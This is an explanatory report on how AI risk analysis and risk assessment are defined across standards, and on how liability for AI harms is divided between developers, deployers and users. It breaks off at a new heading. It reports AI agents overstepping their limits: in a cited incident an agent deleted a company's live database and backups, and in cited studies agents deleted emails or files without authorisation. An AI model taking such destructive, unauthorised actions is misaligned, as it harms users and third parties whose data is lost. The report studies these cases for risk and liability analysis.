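# Risk analysis and risk assessment for AI systems, and how responsibility for harm is divided between developers and others

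## Risk, harm and the parties involved in an AI system

Risk assessment of an AI system means estimating what harm the system could do and deciding whether that risk is acceptable. It is mostly done before release, though standards bodies disagree about exactly what the term covers. After a system has injured someone or destroyed something of value, a court, an insurer or the parties themselves have to decide who is responsible for the harm and who pays. Risk assessment and responsibility for harm share a few terms, which writers on AI often treat as interchangeable, as Khlaaf (2023) complained in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*.

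### Hazard, risk and harm

A hazard is a source of possible harm. If a model tends to delete files when an instruction is ambiguous, that tendency is a hazard, even if no files have been lost yet. Article 3(2) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, defines risk by combining how likely a harm is with how severe it would be (European Commission, *Article 3*). Khlaaf's example of a hazard is a language model whose output encodes bias that harms some groups more than others. To state the risk, Khlaaf adds a severity grade ("critical", because several people might suffer injury) and a likelihood of between one in a thousand and one in ten.

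The same hazard can carry a large risk in one place and almost none in another. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, explain the difference with two ideas from disaster research: exposure, which is what the hazard could reach, and vulnerability, which is how badly the exposed thing would suffer. They find the definition in Article 3(2) insufficient for reducing risk, because a probability and a severity do not show where to intervene. In the case of the file-deleting model, someone can retrain it, keep it away from valuable files, or keep copies that it cannot touch. Retraining falls to whoever made the model, but the other two measures usually fall to somebody else, which is one reason why responsibility for AI harms is hard to assign to a single party.

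Article 3 does not define harm. Its closest equivalent is a list of outcomes that make an event a "serious incident": death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. This report uses "harm" in its ordinary sense of damage to someone's health, property or other interests.

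A wrong is different from a harm. *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas, Lacey and Howard, 2025) gives the example of a reckless driver who hits nobody, and who may have done wrong without doing harm. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI counterpart: a woman asks an agent (a model with tools that let it act) to suggest which emails she might delete, and the agent deletes several on its own. All of them were promotions, so she has a grievance but no loss. Across 286 test tasks and 6,864 runs, agents overstepped what the user had authorised 19.2% of the time. In matched tasks, they did so at similar rates whether the act would cause direct damage (17.9%) or not (20.8%). Harmless cases matter when estimating risk, because the next one may cause harm, but they leave no loss to divide between the parties.

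### From developer to user

A developer builds or trains a model or an AI system and supplies it. A deployer puts the system to use in a service or an organisation, often after configuring it. A user gives it instructions in a particular case. An accident in April 2026 involved someone in each of these roles and a few other parties. Leib (2026) reported it for ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

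Anthropic trained the model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cursor built a coding agent around it. Such an agent needs a program, usually called a harness, that passes instructions to the model, gives it tools and runs the commands it produces. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, gave the agent a routine task in its staging environment, a test copy of the live system. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and issued a command that deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company hosting PocketOS's data. This also deleted the live database and its backups, in about nine seconds. Three months of reservations disappeared, and the disruption lasted 30 hours before Railway recovered the data.

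The explanations differed, though they can all be true. Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, complained that Railway's interface had not asked for confirmation, and pointed out that Cursor's published advice stresses human approval for privileged operations. Jake Cooper, who runs Railway, blamed a "rogue customer AI" holding an access token with full permissions, but conceded that the agent had reached an old entry point that lacked Railway's usual delay on deletions. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, emphasised the instruction, which had not confined the agent to the staging environment.

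The AI Act classifies the parties a little differently. A "provider" develops a model or system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A firm that integrates a model into its own system is a "downstream provider", even if it supplied the model itself. A "deployer" is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Under these definitions, Cursor looks like a provider and PocketOS like a deployer, although by function Cursor was the deployer and someone at PocketOS was the user. Article 3 does not define "user". The functional labels are better for working out who contributed what, but one has to consult the Act to determine legal duties. One company can also hold two roles, as OpenAI does when it supplies both a model and Codex, its coding agent.

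The same model can behave measurably differently in harnesses built by different parties. Ji and colleagues ran Codex-5.1-mini in two harnesses. It produced a clarifying question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness and in 10.5% of runs in the open-source OpenCode. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested five models in each of four harnesses and found that the same change of harness could raise one model's success rate and lower another's. A flaw attributed to the model may therefore show up in one firm's product and stay hidden in another's, and the developer cannot learn which products will show it by testing the model alone.

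### Responsibility before and after a harm

Responsibility can concern a harm that someone ought to prevent, as in "the developer is responsible for the agent's safety", or one that has already happened, as in "the developer is responsible for the lost database". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), which builds on the work of the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, calls the first kind role-responsibility, meaning the tasks and duties that come with a position. Legal liability is of the second kind because it requires an actual harm. Role-responsibility and liability often do not coincide. A developer may run every test it owed and still see a customer's files vanish, while a deployer may skip every check for a year without any harm occurring.

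People tend to judge a party afterwards by the duty it had beforehand, so duties should be assigned sensibly. Porter and colleagues propose that a role-responsibility should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. Commonly, the user must approve each command before an agent runs it. Ji and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve 93% of these prompts. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, examined 290 public reports of agents mishandling files and found 80 in which approval had been automatic and 31 in which the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the command. A duty to spot the one dangerous command among hundreds of opaque ones is barely achievable, if at all, and blaming the user later for missing it is flawed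 for the same reason.

Looking back, "who was responsible?" can be a question about cause, moral blame, legal fault or the duty to pay.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind, because a party need only have been one of several causes. A storm can cause damage to a house without being to blame for it. Moral blame requires more. On Porter and colleagues' account, the party must have been able to act otherwise, must have been reasonably able to foresee the result, and must have fallen short of the care it owed to others. An engineer who knows that a model deletes files but keeps quiet to protect a launch date deserves blame. Legal fault is a failure to take the care that the law requires. A firm that skips a test any careful firm would have run is at fault even if everyone there meant well.

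A party with none of these failings may still have to pay. An employer pays for the damage that its delivery driver negligently causes, however carefully it chose and trained the driver. Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability, while *What's my role?* (2024) allows that a party can be vicariously responsible, meaning responsible for another's act, without having contributed to the harm itself. The two positions are consistent if the causation requirement can be met by someone else's wrongful act, not just the payer's. Other rules also require payment without fault, and they matter a good deal for developers.

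An AI agent can cause harm but cannot be held liable for it. Porter and colleagues note that no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, so it can neither owe a duty of care nor pay compensation. When Crane confronted the agent that had wiped the PocketOS database, it wrote what reads like a confession, including the words "I didn't verify". That text may help an engineer reconstruct the accident, but it doesn't change who pays for the damage.

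### The deleted-records case

The PocketOS accident is too tangled to compare rules on, and the data came back. An invented case with fewer parts works better.

A developer supplies a language model that sometimes deletes records when an instruction is ambiguous. A deployer builds a bookkeeping agent on the model and writes its standing instructions, the text that accompanies every task. In them, the deployer tells the agent to keep accounts clear of outdated entries but doesn't specify whether to archive or delete them. A user, a self-employed bookkeeper who subscribes to the service, asks the agent to tidy up a client's old records, which is ambiguous in the same way. The agent deletes the only copy of the records. The client, who was not involved in any of this, loses records worth 100,000 dollars.

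Because of the model's flaw, an ambiguity in either the user's request or the deployer's standing instructions was enough to cause the deletion, so making only one of them precise would not have prevented it. Without the flaw, the model would have kept the records despite both ambiguities. The facts leave open what the developer knew, what anyone tested and what the contracts provide, because the answers depend on these points.

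Experiments support the model's part in this scenario. Ji and colleagues took 69 kinds of software-maintenance task, kept the environment fixed and varied only the wording of the instruction. When the wording named its target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were entirely correct. With the vaguest targets, only 8.6% of such runs were entirely correct, and in 75.1% the agent acted on something the user had not meant. The researchers had switched off confirmation prompts, so these figures describe agents working unsupervised. In October 2026, Huang and colleagues tested more recent models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, by blurring or removing the constraints on what the agent may touch and what it must preserve. The agents' completion rate fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but their compliance with the constraints fell by 73 points. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, since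 no agent can reliably obey a rule it never received. The result is still relevant to dividing a loss, because it shows how much can depend on what the instructing party left out.

*CONTRA* (2026), which bears on the deployer's part, tested the configurations of personalisable agents for dangerous behaviour. When instructions were incomplete or ambiguous, agents occasionally mass-deleted files or messages without asking the user first, though nobody had explicitly requested the deletion. Harmful actions were more likely when a periodic trigger started the agent's work than when a person was talking to it.

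Mixed causes are also common. Zhong and colleagues traced a cause to the model in 168 of their 290 reports, to the harness in 218 and to the user's review in 105. Those counts add up to 491, so at least 101 reports must involve more than one of the three. Because the reports are public complaints, they cannot show how often agents destroy files in general, but they do show that permanent loss happens. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the cases involved damage that nobody could fully undo.

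The artificial part of the case is that either ambiguity, the deployer's or the user's, would have been enough on its own to cause the records to be sent. Neither Ji and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues varied a deployer's text and a user's text independently, so their results don't show how often this happens. The case includes this overlap because it makes responsibility hard to divide, since the deployer and the user can each truthfully say that the records would have been sent anyway.

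Two questions remain. What must the developer and the deployer estimate and decide before release? How should they and the user divide the 100,000 dollars once the records are gone?

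## What "risk analysis" and "risk assessment" mean

Standards bodies mostly agree that estimating a risk and deciding whether it is acceptable are separate activities, but they disagree about what to call them. Some standards treat "risk analysis" as one step of "risk assessment", others treat assessment as a step of analysis, and at least one uses the terms interchangeably. So when a company says it has carried out a risk analysis, customers can't tell from that alone whether it decided if the risk was acceptable.

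### The competing usages

*Risk management* (2018), usually called ISO 31000, contains guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that any organisation can apply to any kind of risk. In it, risk assessment is the whole process of identification, analysis and evaluation. Identification means finding and describing the risks. Analysis means understanding them and, where appropriate, working out how large they are, given the likelihood of events, the size of the consequences and the effectiveness of existing safeguards. Evaluation means comparing the result with criteria that the organisation has set. The organisation may then do nothing, analyse the risk further, look for ways to reduce it, or reconsider its objectives. Reducing the risk, which ISO calls treatment, comes after the assessment.

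*Information technology* (ISO/IEC 23894, 2023), which ISO wrote with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), applies this scheme to AI. It keeps the order of clauses in ISO 31000 and adds guidance specific to AI, so analysis is again one part of assessment. It includes a note that standards define "risk" differently. In ISO 31000, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whether welcome or unwelcome, while safety standards count only bad outcomes.

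In the deleted-records case, the client's loss is a risk to the developer under ISO 31000 insofar as it affects something the developer wants, such as keeping its customers or staying within the law. Under a safety standard, damage to the client's property is harm regardless of what the developer wants.

Safety engineers also define the scope of risk analysis differently. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, is for committees that write product safety standards. It defines risk analysis as using the available information to identify hazards and estimate the risk, and risk assessment as that analysis plus an evaluation of the risk. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), or ISO 14971, has nearly the same definitions for medical devices, including software.

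Assessment therefore ends with a judgement about acceptability, as in ISO 31000, but analysis now includes the search for hazards. This difference matters to anyone who commissions an analysis of the bookkeeping agent. Under Guide 51, the engineer must look for hazards and may discover that vague standing instructions are one of them. If the contract uses "analysis" in the ISO 31000 sense, the engineer can correctly estimate every item on a list somebody else drew up and never notice the instructions.

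At least one attempt to merge the two vocabularies failed to resolve whether identification is part of analysis. A proposal circulated through ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, called for revising the 1999 edition of Guide 51 to stay within the definitions of ISO's general risk vocabulary. The 2014 edition still treated identification as part of analysis. The current version of ISO's general vocabulary, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces unaltered, still lists identification and analysis as separate parts of assessment.

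Food regulators use the terms nearly the other way round. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards under two United Nations agencies, treats risk analysis as the broad term and risk assessment, risk management and risk communication as its components. Risk assessment is scientific work in four steps: identifying the hazard, describing the harm it does, estimating how much of it people take in, and combining these into an estimate of the risk. Risk management is weighing the options and choosing among them. The glossary of the Society for Risk Analysis, an international association of researchers and practitioners, gives a narrow definition of risk analysis, close to ISO's, but also notes a broader sense, common among the society's own members, that includes assessment, communication, management and policy.

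The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has treated the two terms as synonyms. Its online glossary lists a definition from Special Publication 800-30, an information security manual titled *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, in which risk assessment is the process of identifying, estimating and prioritising risks and is "Synonymous with risk analysis". The assessment described in the guide ends with determining how large the risk is. The organisation decides beforehand, in a stage called framing, how much risk it will tolerate, and applies that tolerance after the assessment, when it chooses a response. So neither term includes deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The guide was intended to be consistent with ISO's standards, but it differs from them on this point.

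Not all of NIST's other publications follow the manual. Two on systems security engineering use ISO's separate definitions of the two terms, and an older guide defines risk assessment to include identifying additional safeguards that would reduce the harm. NIST's glossary entry for *risk analysis* includes ISO's definition of risk assessment, even though that definition treats risk analysis as only one part of risk assessment.

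The table shows where each step falls.

| Usage | Finding hazards or risks | Estimating likelihood and severity | Judging acceptability | Choosing measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | Identification, within assessment | Analysis, within assessment | Evaluation, within assessment | Treatment, after assessment |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 and ISO 14971 | Analysis, within assessment | Analysis, within assessment | Evaluation, within assessment | Risk reduction or control, after assessment |
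| Codex Alimentarius | Assessment, within analysis | Assessment, within analysis | Management, within analysis | Management, within analysis |
| NIST SP 800-30 | Assessment, also called analysis | Assessment, also called analysis | Response, after assessment | Response, after assessment |

In the rest of this report, risk analysis means working out how a harm could happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Risk evaluation means comparing that estimate with a criterion. Risk assessment means the whole process of identifying, analysing and evaluating risks, as in ISO 31000. Khlaaf complains that people confuse risk assessment with risk management, which is an organisation's continuous handling of all its risks and includes assessing a particular system as only one component.

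### The words in AI law and guidance

Article 9 of the AI Act requires a risk management system for the AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as many of those that employers use to select job applicants. The Act defines neither risk analysis nor risk assessment. Under Article 9, the provider must identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and then estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and foreseeable misuse. The provider must then evaluate further risks that monitoring brings to light and adopt measures against them. This wording is unusual because analysis seems to stop before estimation, which ISO 31000 and Guide 51 both make the core of analysis. Article 9 still requires a judgement of acceptability, since the measures must leave a residual risk that the provider can judge acceptable, but it sets no numerical level.

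NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) mostly avoids the problem by organising the work under other terms, namely govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping covers the system's context, its likely impacts and the organisation's tolerance for risk. Measuring covers tests and metrics. Managing includes deciding whether development or deployment should proceed, though an organisation can make a preliminary decision to drop a project straight after mapping. NIST does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate.

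The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is more detailed than either. Developers of the most advanced models can choose to sign it as a way to comply with the AI Act. The relevant part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only systemic risks, which are roughly the large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Every signatory has to consider four of these: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Losing one client's records is far too small a harm to qualify, but the structure of the process would work just as well for a small risk.

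A signatory goes through the full process at least once before it puts a model on the market. It begins by identifying risks, which means compiling a list by a structured method and writing scenarios for each risk on it. It then analyses every listed risk. The analysis has five elements, which may overlap and which the signatory may have to repeat:

- gathering information that does not depend on the model, for example from incident databases or expert interviews
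- testing the model
- modelling how the harm would unfold
- estimating its probability and severity
- monitoring the model after release

Next, the signatory determines whether the risks are acceptable, individually and overall. It must have already described and justified its criteria in a standing document, its safety framework. For each risk, it normally defines measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests may have missed some of the model's capabilities and someone may get around the safeguards. If the risks are acceptable, the signatory may proceed. If they are not, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and start again from identification. Afterwards, it reports to the EU's AI Office why it found the risks acceptable, under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning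 would fail, and how it decided to proceed.

This is ISO 31000's sequence with a loop added, but it uses a different kind of criterion. The tiers must refer to the model's capabilities, while a signatory "may additionally incorporate" the estimate of probability and severity. A developer could therefore estimate the probability of a catastrophe in its analysis and then base its decision mainly on whether the model can perform certain dangerous tasks, though it must still take the analysis into account. The drafters presumably preferred capabilities because a developer can test for them, whereas estimating the probability of an event that has never happened is mostly guesswork.

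AI developers use "evaluation" differently from ISO. To them, a model evaluation is a test, such as a benchmark or an attempt by hired attackers to make the model misbehave. The Code treats these tests as part of analysis, whereas ISO's risk evaluation corresponds to the step the Code calls acceptance determination. A developer that reports having "completed all evaluations" may therefore have only finished testing, without deciding whether the risk is acceptable. In the Code, "assessment" generally includes the determination of acceptability, but in the rule on safety margins it refers to the findings that go into that determination.

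### Why keep the estimate apart from the decision

Testing can expose a mistaken risk estimate, but it can't show whether a risk is acceptable. If the developer puts the chance of a destructive deletion at 1 in 10,000 tasks and it is really 1 in 500, more testing can reveal the error. Whether 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on what the agent is worth to its users, what a loss does to the people who suffer it, and whether those people had any say. Experts in testing models have no special knowledge of these matters. The decision needs someone who understands the estimate and has the authority to accept the risk. ISO calls this person the "risk owner", meaning the one with both the accountability and the authority to manage a risk.

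The standards differ on whose values the criterion for acceptable risk should reflect. Under ISO 31000, it should reflect the organisation's own values, objectives and resources, but the organisation should also consider its obligations and the views of others affected by its decisions. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines a tolerable risk as one that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to set objective criteria but doesn't specify acceptable levels of risk. Signatories of the EU Code write their own criteria and must disclose whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed.

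The client in the deleted-records case is not represented in any of the organisations that would set these criteria. A developer that consulted only its own values might readily accept losses that fall on strangers. Guide 51 rules that out in principle, but nobody has asked the public what level of record loss it would tolerate.

The classic statement of the separation is *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), in which a committee of the US National Research Council examined how federal agencies regulated chemicals that might cause cancer or other disease. One worry at the time was that agencies let the regulation they wanted shape their scientific findings. The committee described risk assessment as four steps (hazard identification, dose-response assessment, exposure assessment and risk characterisation), which the Codex scheme closely resembles. It described risk management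 as the choice among possible regulatory actions, which could weigh political, economic and technical considerations. It recommended that agencies keep the two clearly distinct, so that a reader could tell what the evidence supported from what the agency had chosen to do.

The 1983 committee's "assessment" ends with the estimate of risk. It covers what ISO 31000 calls identification and analysis, and leaves the judgement of whether the risk is acceptable to "management". ISO's "assessment" includes that judgement, so anyone who follows the committee's recommendation to separate "assessment" from "management" but uses ISO's definitions will draw the line one step too late.

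The committee wanted a conceptual separation. It advised against moving the scientists into a separate institution, since assessors and regulators need to talk to each other. The Codex rules similarly call for functional separation with regular interaction. Under ISO 31000, an evaluation can end with a request for more analysis. A small AI company could follow the 1983 advice with a single team if the team wrote down its estimate before arguing about the launch and recorded who accepted the risk. A single team would find it hard to resist the pressure of a launch date, which is a reason to have someone else check the estimate.

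### The objection from inductive risk

Philosophers of science have long argued against the idea that experts can supply facts and leave the values to others. Richard Rudner set out the argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a matter of ethics, so accepting a hypothesis involves an ethical judgement. In Rudner's example, we would want far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

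Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), argued that it arises well before the final conclusion, when scientists choose methods and describe data. In one of Douglas's cases, from rat studies of the toxic pollutant dioxin, pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of liver tissue because some slides were borderline. Classing borderline slides as tumours makes a pathologist more likely to overstate the danger and less likely to understate it, and examining the slides can't determine which error is preferable.

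Tests of AI agents also produce borderline cases. Suppose the developer gives the bookkeeping agent 10,000 ambiguous requests to tidy up records. In 4 runs, it permanently deletes records that it should have kept. In another 16, it moves them to a folder that empties itself after 30 days. If only the first kind counts as a deletion, the rate is 0.4 per 1,000. If both kinds count, it is 2 per 1,000. If the developer's limit is 1 per 1,000, the agent passes by the first count and fails by the second. An analyst who reports only one of these rates has in effect made the release decision while appearing only to describe the results.

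ISO 31000 covers part of this problem. It lists biases, perceptions of risk and judgements among the things that may influence an analysis, and recommends documenting them and telling the decision-makers. A better analyst would be less biased, but on Rudner's and Douglas's argument, even a flawless analyst would have to decide how to classify those 16 runs.

Richard Jeffrey's well-known reply, in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), was that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They can report how probable a hypothesis is, and whoever has to act can combine that with their own values. Rudner had anticipated this and answered that stating a probability means accepting the hypothesis that this is the probability. That seems right, but the problem is smaller, because a manager who sees both counts, 4 and 16, can apply the values of the company, or of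 its customers, to the doubtful runs.

Jeffrey's reply works less well when the analyst reports a label. Katie Steele, in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012), observed that advisers often have to translate their beliefs into a coarser standard scale, and that choosing the nearest category means weighing one error against another. AI developers do this routinely, and the EU Code allows risk estimates to be qualitative scores such as "moderate" or "critical".

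Gregor Betz proposed in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) that scientists hedge their claims until hardly any doubt remains. In the example, the analyst would report a rate between 0.4 and 2 per 1,000, ignoring sampling error. The limit of 1 falls inside that range, so the analyst hasn't made the manager's decision. But thin evidence produces very wide ranges. For a catastrophe that no AI system has yet caused, the range might run from negligible to intolerable, which wouldn't help a manager much.

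A more practical reply is to have the people with authority make the value judgements inside the analysis too, in advance and in public. The 1983 committee recognised that the science of its day involved policy choices. For instance, regulators had to extrapolate from high doses in animals to low doses in people, and the evidence was not enough to determine how. The committee recommended uniform written guidelines on which inference to draw in such cases. Codex calls such guidelines risk assessment policy and makes risk managers responsible for setting them. The developer and the deployer of the bookkeeping agent could agree before testing that any loss a user cannot undo within a day counts as a deletion. The analyst would then have a rule for classifying the 16 runs.

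Heather Douglas argues in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) that values may influence how much evidence a scientist demands but must not replace evidence. By that standard, the analyst may count the doubtful runs as deletions because losing a client's only records is serious, but it would be illegitimate to leave them out because the launch is on Monday.

The objection succeeds against anyone who calls an analysis value-free. It is a much weaker argument against separating analysis from evaluation, because how to classify a doubtful run is still a different question from how many clients' records it is acceptable to lose. If anything, the objection adds a reason to separate them. Suppose the analyst counts every doubtful run as a deletion without telling the manager, who then adds a safety margin. The company has been cautious twice, and nobody there can tell by how much.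 If the analyst instead counts doubtful runs as harmless without saying so, that choice can cancel out the manager's whole margin.

### What "low risk" leaves out

Suppose the developer's documentation for the model contains the line "Unintended deletion of records: low risk", and the deployer reads it before building the bookkeeping agent. The line could have come from several quite different activities.

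The line might be pure analysis, in which someone estimated a probability and a severity, looked up the combination on a chart and got "low". Under the European Commission's Code, a signatory can produce this kind of score before determining whether the risk is acceptable. The line might instead record an evaluation, in which a manager compared 0.4 per 1,000 with the limit of 1 per 1,000 and approved the release. In that case, the line leaves out the limit, which is the important fact. It might also be a ranking, in which deletion came below worse problems, such as leaking clients' bank details. Prioritising of this kind is part of assessment in NIST's manual. Or a lawyer might have written the line to mean that the system falls outside the AI Act's high-risk category. The Act assigns systems to that category largely by what they are for, so the lawyer would not have needed an estimate of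 how often this one deletes anything.

Even a careful estimate can mislead if it is given without units, because a risk that is "low" for a single request may not be low over a year. If the deployer expects 50,000 ambiguous requests a year, a rate of 0.4 deletions per 1,000 requests means about 20 permanent losses. A rate of 2 per 1,000 means about 100 cases in which records are either already gone or due to be deleted within 30 days.

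A risk rating can also obscure which safeguards the analyst assumed. Several definitions in NIST's glossary allow an assessment to take account of safeguards "planned or in place", so an analyst could rate a risk "low" by assuming that every deployer will keep backups. In the deleted-records case, the agent destroyed the only copy.

A more useful entry would read: "In 10,000 ambiguous test requests, the model permanently deleted records in 4 runs and moved them to a self-emptying folder in 16. The head of product accepted this result, using a limit of 1 permanent deletion per 1,000 requests and assuming that deployers keep backups." A deployer without backups would know from that assumption that the acceptance did not cover its service.

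## Analysing a risk from an AI system, step by step

The test results show how the model behaved, but not how often a deployer's own clients will lose records. That depends on how many ambiguous requests its users send, what the agent can access and whether the backups work, so the deployer has to do a risk analysis of its own service. Nuclear and aviation engineers have done such analyses for decades, and their sequence of steps is better suited to AI than their data.

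### Boundaries, hazards and scenarios

The analyst begins by describing the system and its use, because the risk may change when the data, the hardware or the deployment conditions change (*CENTRY*, 2026). Khlaaf recommends borrowing a concept from self-driving cars, the "operational design domain", which describes the conditions in which a system should work properly. For example, a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in a storm.

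For the bookkeeping agent, the description might be that it handles the accounts of small businesses, takes typed requests from bookkeepers, can write to the client's records, has no access to bank accounts, and works only when a user asks it to. The last condition matters because *CONTRA* found harmful actions more likely when a periodic trigger started the agent's work. If the deployer later schedules a nightly clean-up, it will need a new estimate.

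The next step is to list the hazards. People tend to list the ones they have already heard about. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) counters this by having the analyst work through what the system can do, what it knows, what access it has and which parts of society it could affect. The analyst also considers how competence, as well as incompetence, could cause harm. For example, an incompetent bookkeeping agent might delete the wrong folder, while a competent one might also find the duplicate on another drive and delete that. *R-BED* (2026) adds that harm can result from intended behaviour or misuse, without any technical failure. For example, the agent may be working exactly as designed when it follows a user's clear instruction to delete records that the client must keep by law.

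The analyst then turns each important hazard into a scenario, a chain of events that ends in harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that each scenario specify the initiating hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the later events in causal order, the points where a safeguard could fail, and the final harm. In the deleted-records case, an ambiguous instruction leads to a deletion, the backup fails, and the records are permanently lost.

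### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards to its causes. The analyst writes "records permanently lost" at the top. That loss requires a deletion AND a failed backup. The deletion requires the model's flaw AND an ambiguity in either the user's request OR the standing instructions.

The analyst uses this logic and a probability for each event at the bottom of the tree to calculate the probability of the harm and identify the "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause it. This tree has two. One consists of the flaw, the user's ambiguity and a failed backup, and the other has the deployer's ambiguity in place of the user's. Both include the flaw and the failed backup, so fixing either would block every route in the tree, while teaching users to write precise requests would block only one.

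An event tree works forwards from a starting event to its possible outcomes. The analyst estimates the frequency of the starting event and the probability of each branch, then calculates the frequency of every outcome. If the starting event is an ambiguous instruction about old records, the tree branches first on whether the model deletes them and then on whether the backup restores them. One outcome is a deletion followed by a successful restoration, which is easy to overlook because no records are lost. It can still be expensive, as PocketOS found during its 30 hours of disruption. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), fault trees and event trees were first used on a large scale in a 1975 study of nuclear reactor accidents.

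Trees become awkward when one fact affects several events. This is easier to handle with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The analyst specifies the probabilities of each variable given the ones that point to it, and can then calculate the probability of any variable and update it when the value of another becomes known.

Suppose the agent can write to the backup storage in 20% of client accounts, and a deletion in those accounts always destroys the backup too, as it did at PocketOS. In the other 80%, the backup fails after 12.5% of deletions. If deletions are equally common in both groups, the backup fails after 30% of all deletions (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.125), but clients in the first group are eight times as likely to lose their records permanently. The network can also be used to infer a cause from an outcome. If a client has permanently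 lost its records, there is a two-thirds chance (0.2 ÷ 0.3) that the agent could write to its backup storage.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) favours Bayesian networks because they can represent a range of values for each variable and don't require data on past catastrophes. But they do require many conditional probabilities. For example, a yes-or-no variable that depends on ten other such variables needs 1,024. Jackson and colleagues also note that standard networks can't contain loops, so they are poor at representing attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other.

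### The estimate for the deleted-records case

An analyst can get numbers from experiments, records of past incidents or experts. Jackson and colleagues find weaknesses in all three. Benchmarks are better at showing that a capability exists than at showing how often it will lead to harm, incident reports are patchy, and experts struggle to make informed estimates without data to calibrate them. The deployer of the bookkeeping agent is in a better position than most because it can measure nearly every step in the chain.

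Suppose the service handles 10,000 tasks a year. The deployer reads a sample and finds that in 2% of tasks the agent meets old records with an ambiguous instruction about them. For the deletion rate, it takes the developer's test result, 4 permanent deletions in 10,000 ambiguous requests, and rounds it up to 1 in 2,000. It then runs trial deletions and finds that the backup fails 30% of the time. The calculation is:

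10,000 × 0.02 × 1/2,000 × 0.3 = 0.03 permanent losses a year

0.03 × 100,000 dollars = 3,000 dollars a year

That means 200 ambiguous tasks a year, one deletion every ten years and one permanent loss about every 33 years. The 3,000 dollars is a long-run average of many years with no losses and an occasional year with a loss of 100,000 dollars.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to much larger risks, multiplying the frequency of the triggering event by the probability that the whole sequence follows and by the harm.

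*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the probability depends on what counts as the event. In this example, the probability of a loss is 3 in a million for a single task, but the probability of at least one loss in a year is about 3%. If the developer supplies its model to a thousand similar services, it should expect about 30 losses a year, totalling 3 million dollars. A deployer could therefore reasonably call the flaw a minor risk while the developer regards it as a certain and expensive problem.

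Multiplying the numbers is valid only if each probability takes the earlier events into account. Suppose the deployer had based its 30% on ordinary disk failures, but the agent could delete every backup. The true failure rate after a deletion would then be 100%, and the expected loss would be 10,000 dollars a year. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume their inputs are independent, and that this is rarely justified. Checking each pair of inputs for dependence is laborious, because five inputs make 10 pairs and ten inputs make 45. Attackers cause a further problem because they learn, as in Touzet and colleagues' example of a phisher who applies lessons from 100 failures to the 101st attempt.

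Some analysts also subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) does for cyberattacks. If human bookkeepers doing the same tasks would cause 0.01 permanent losses of records a year, the agent adds only 0.02 losses a year, or 2,000 dollars. The smaller figure is relevant for choosing between the agent and a person, but an insurer covering the agent would need the full 3,000 dollars.

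### How wrong the estimate could be

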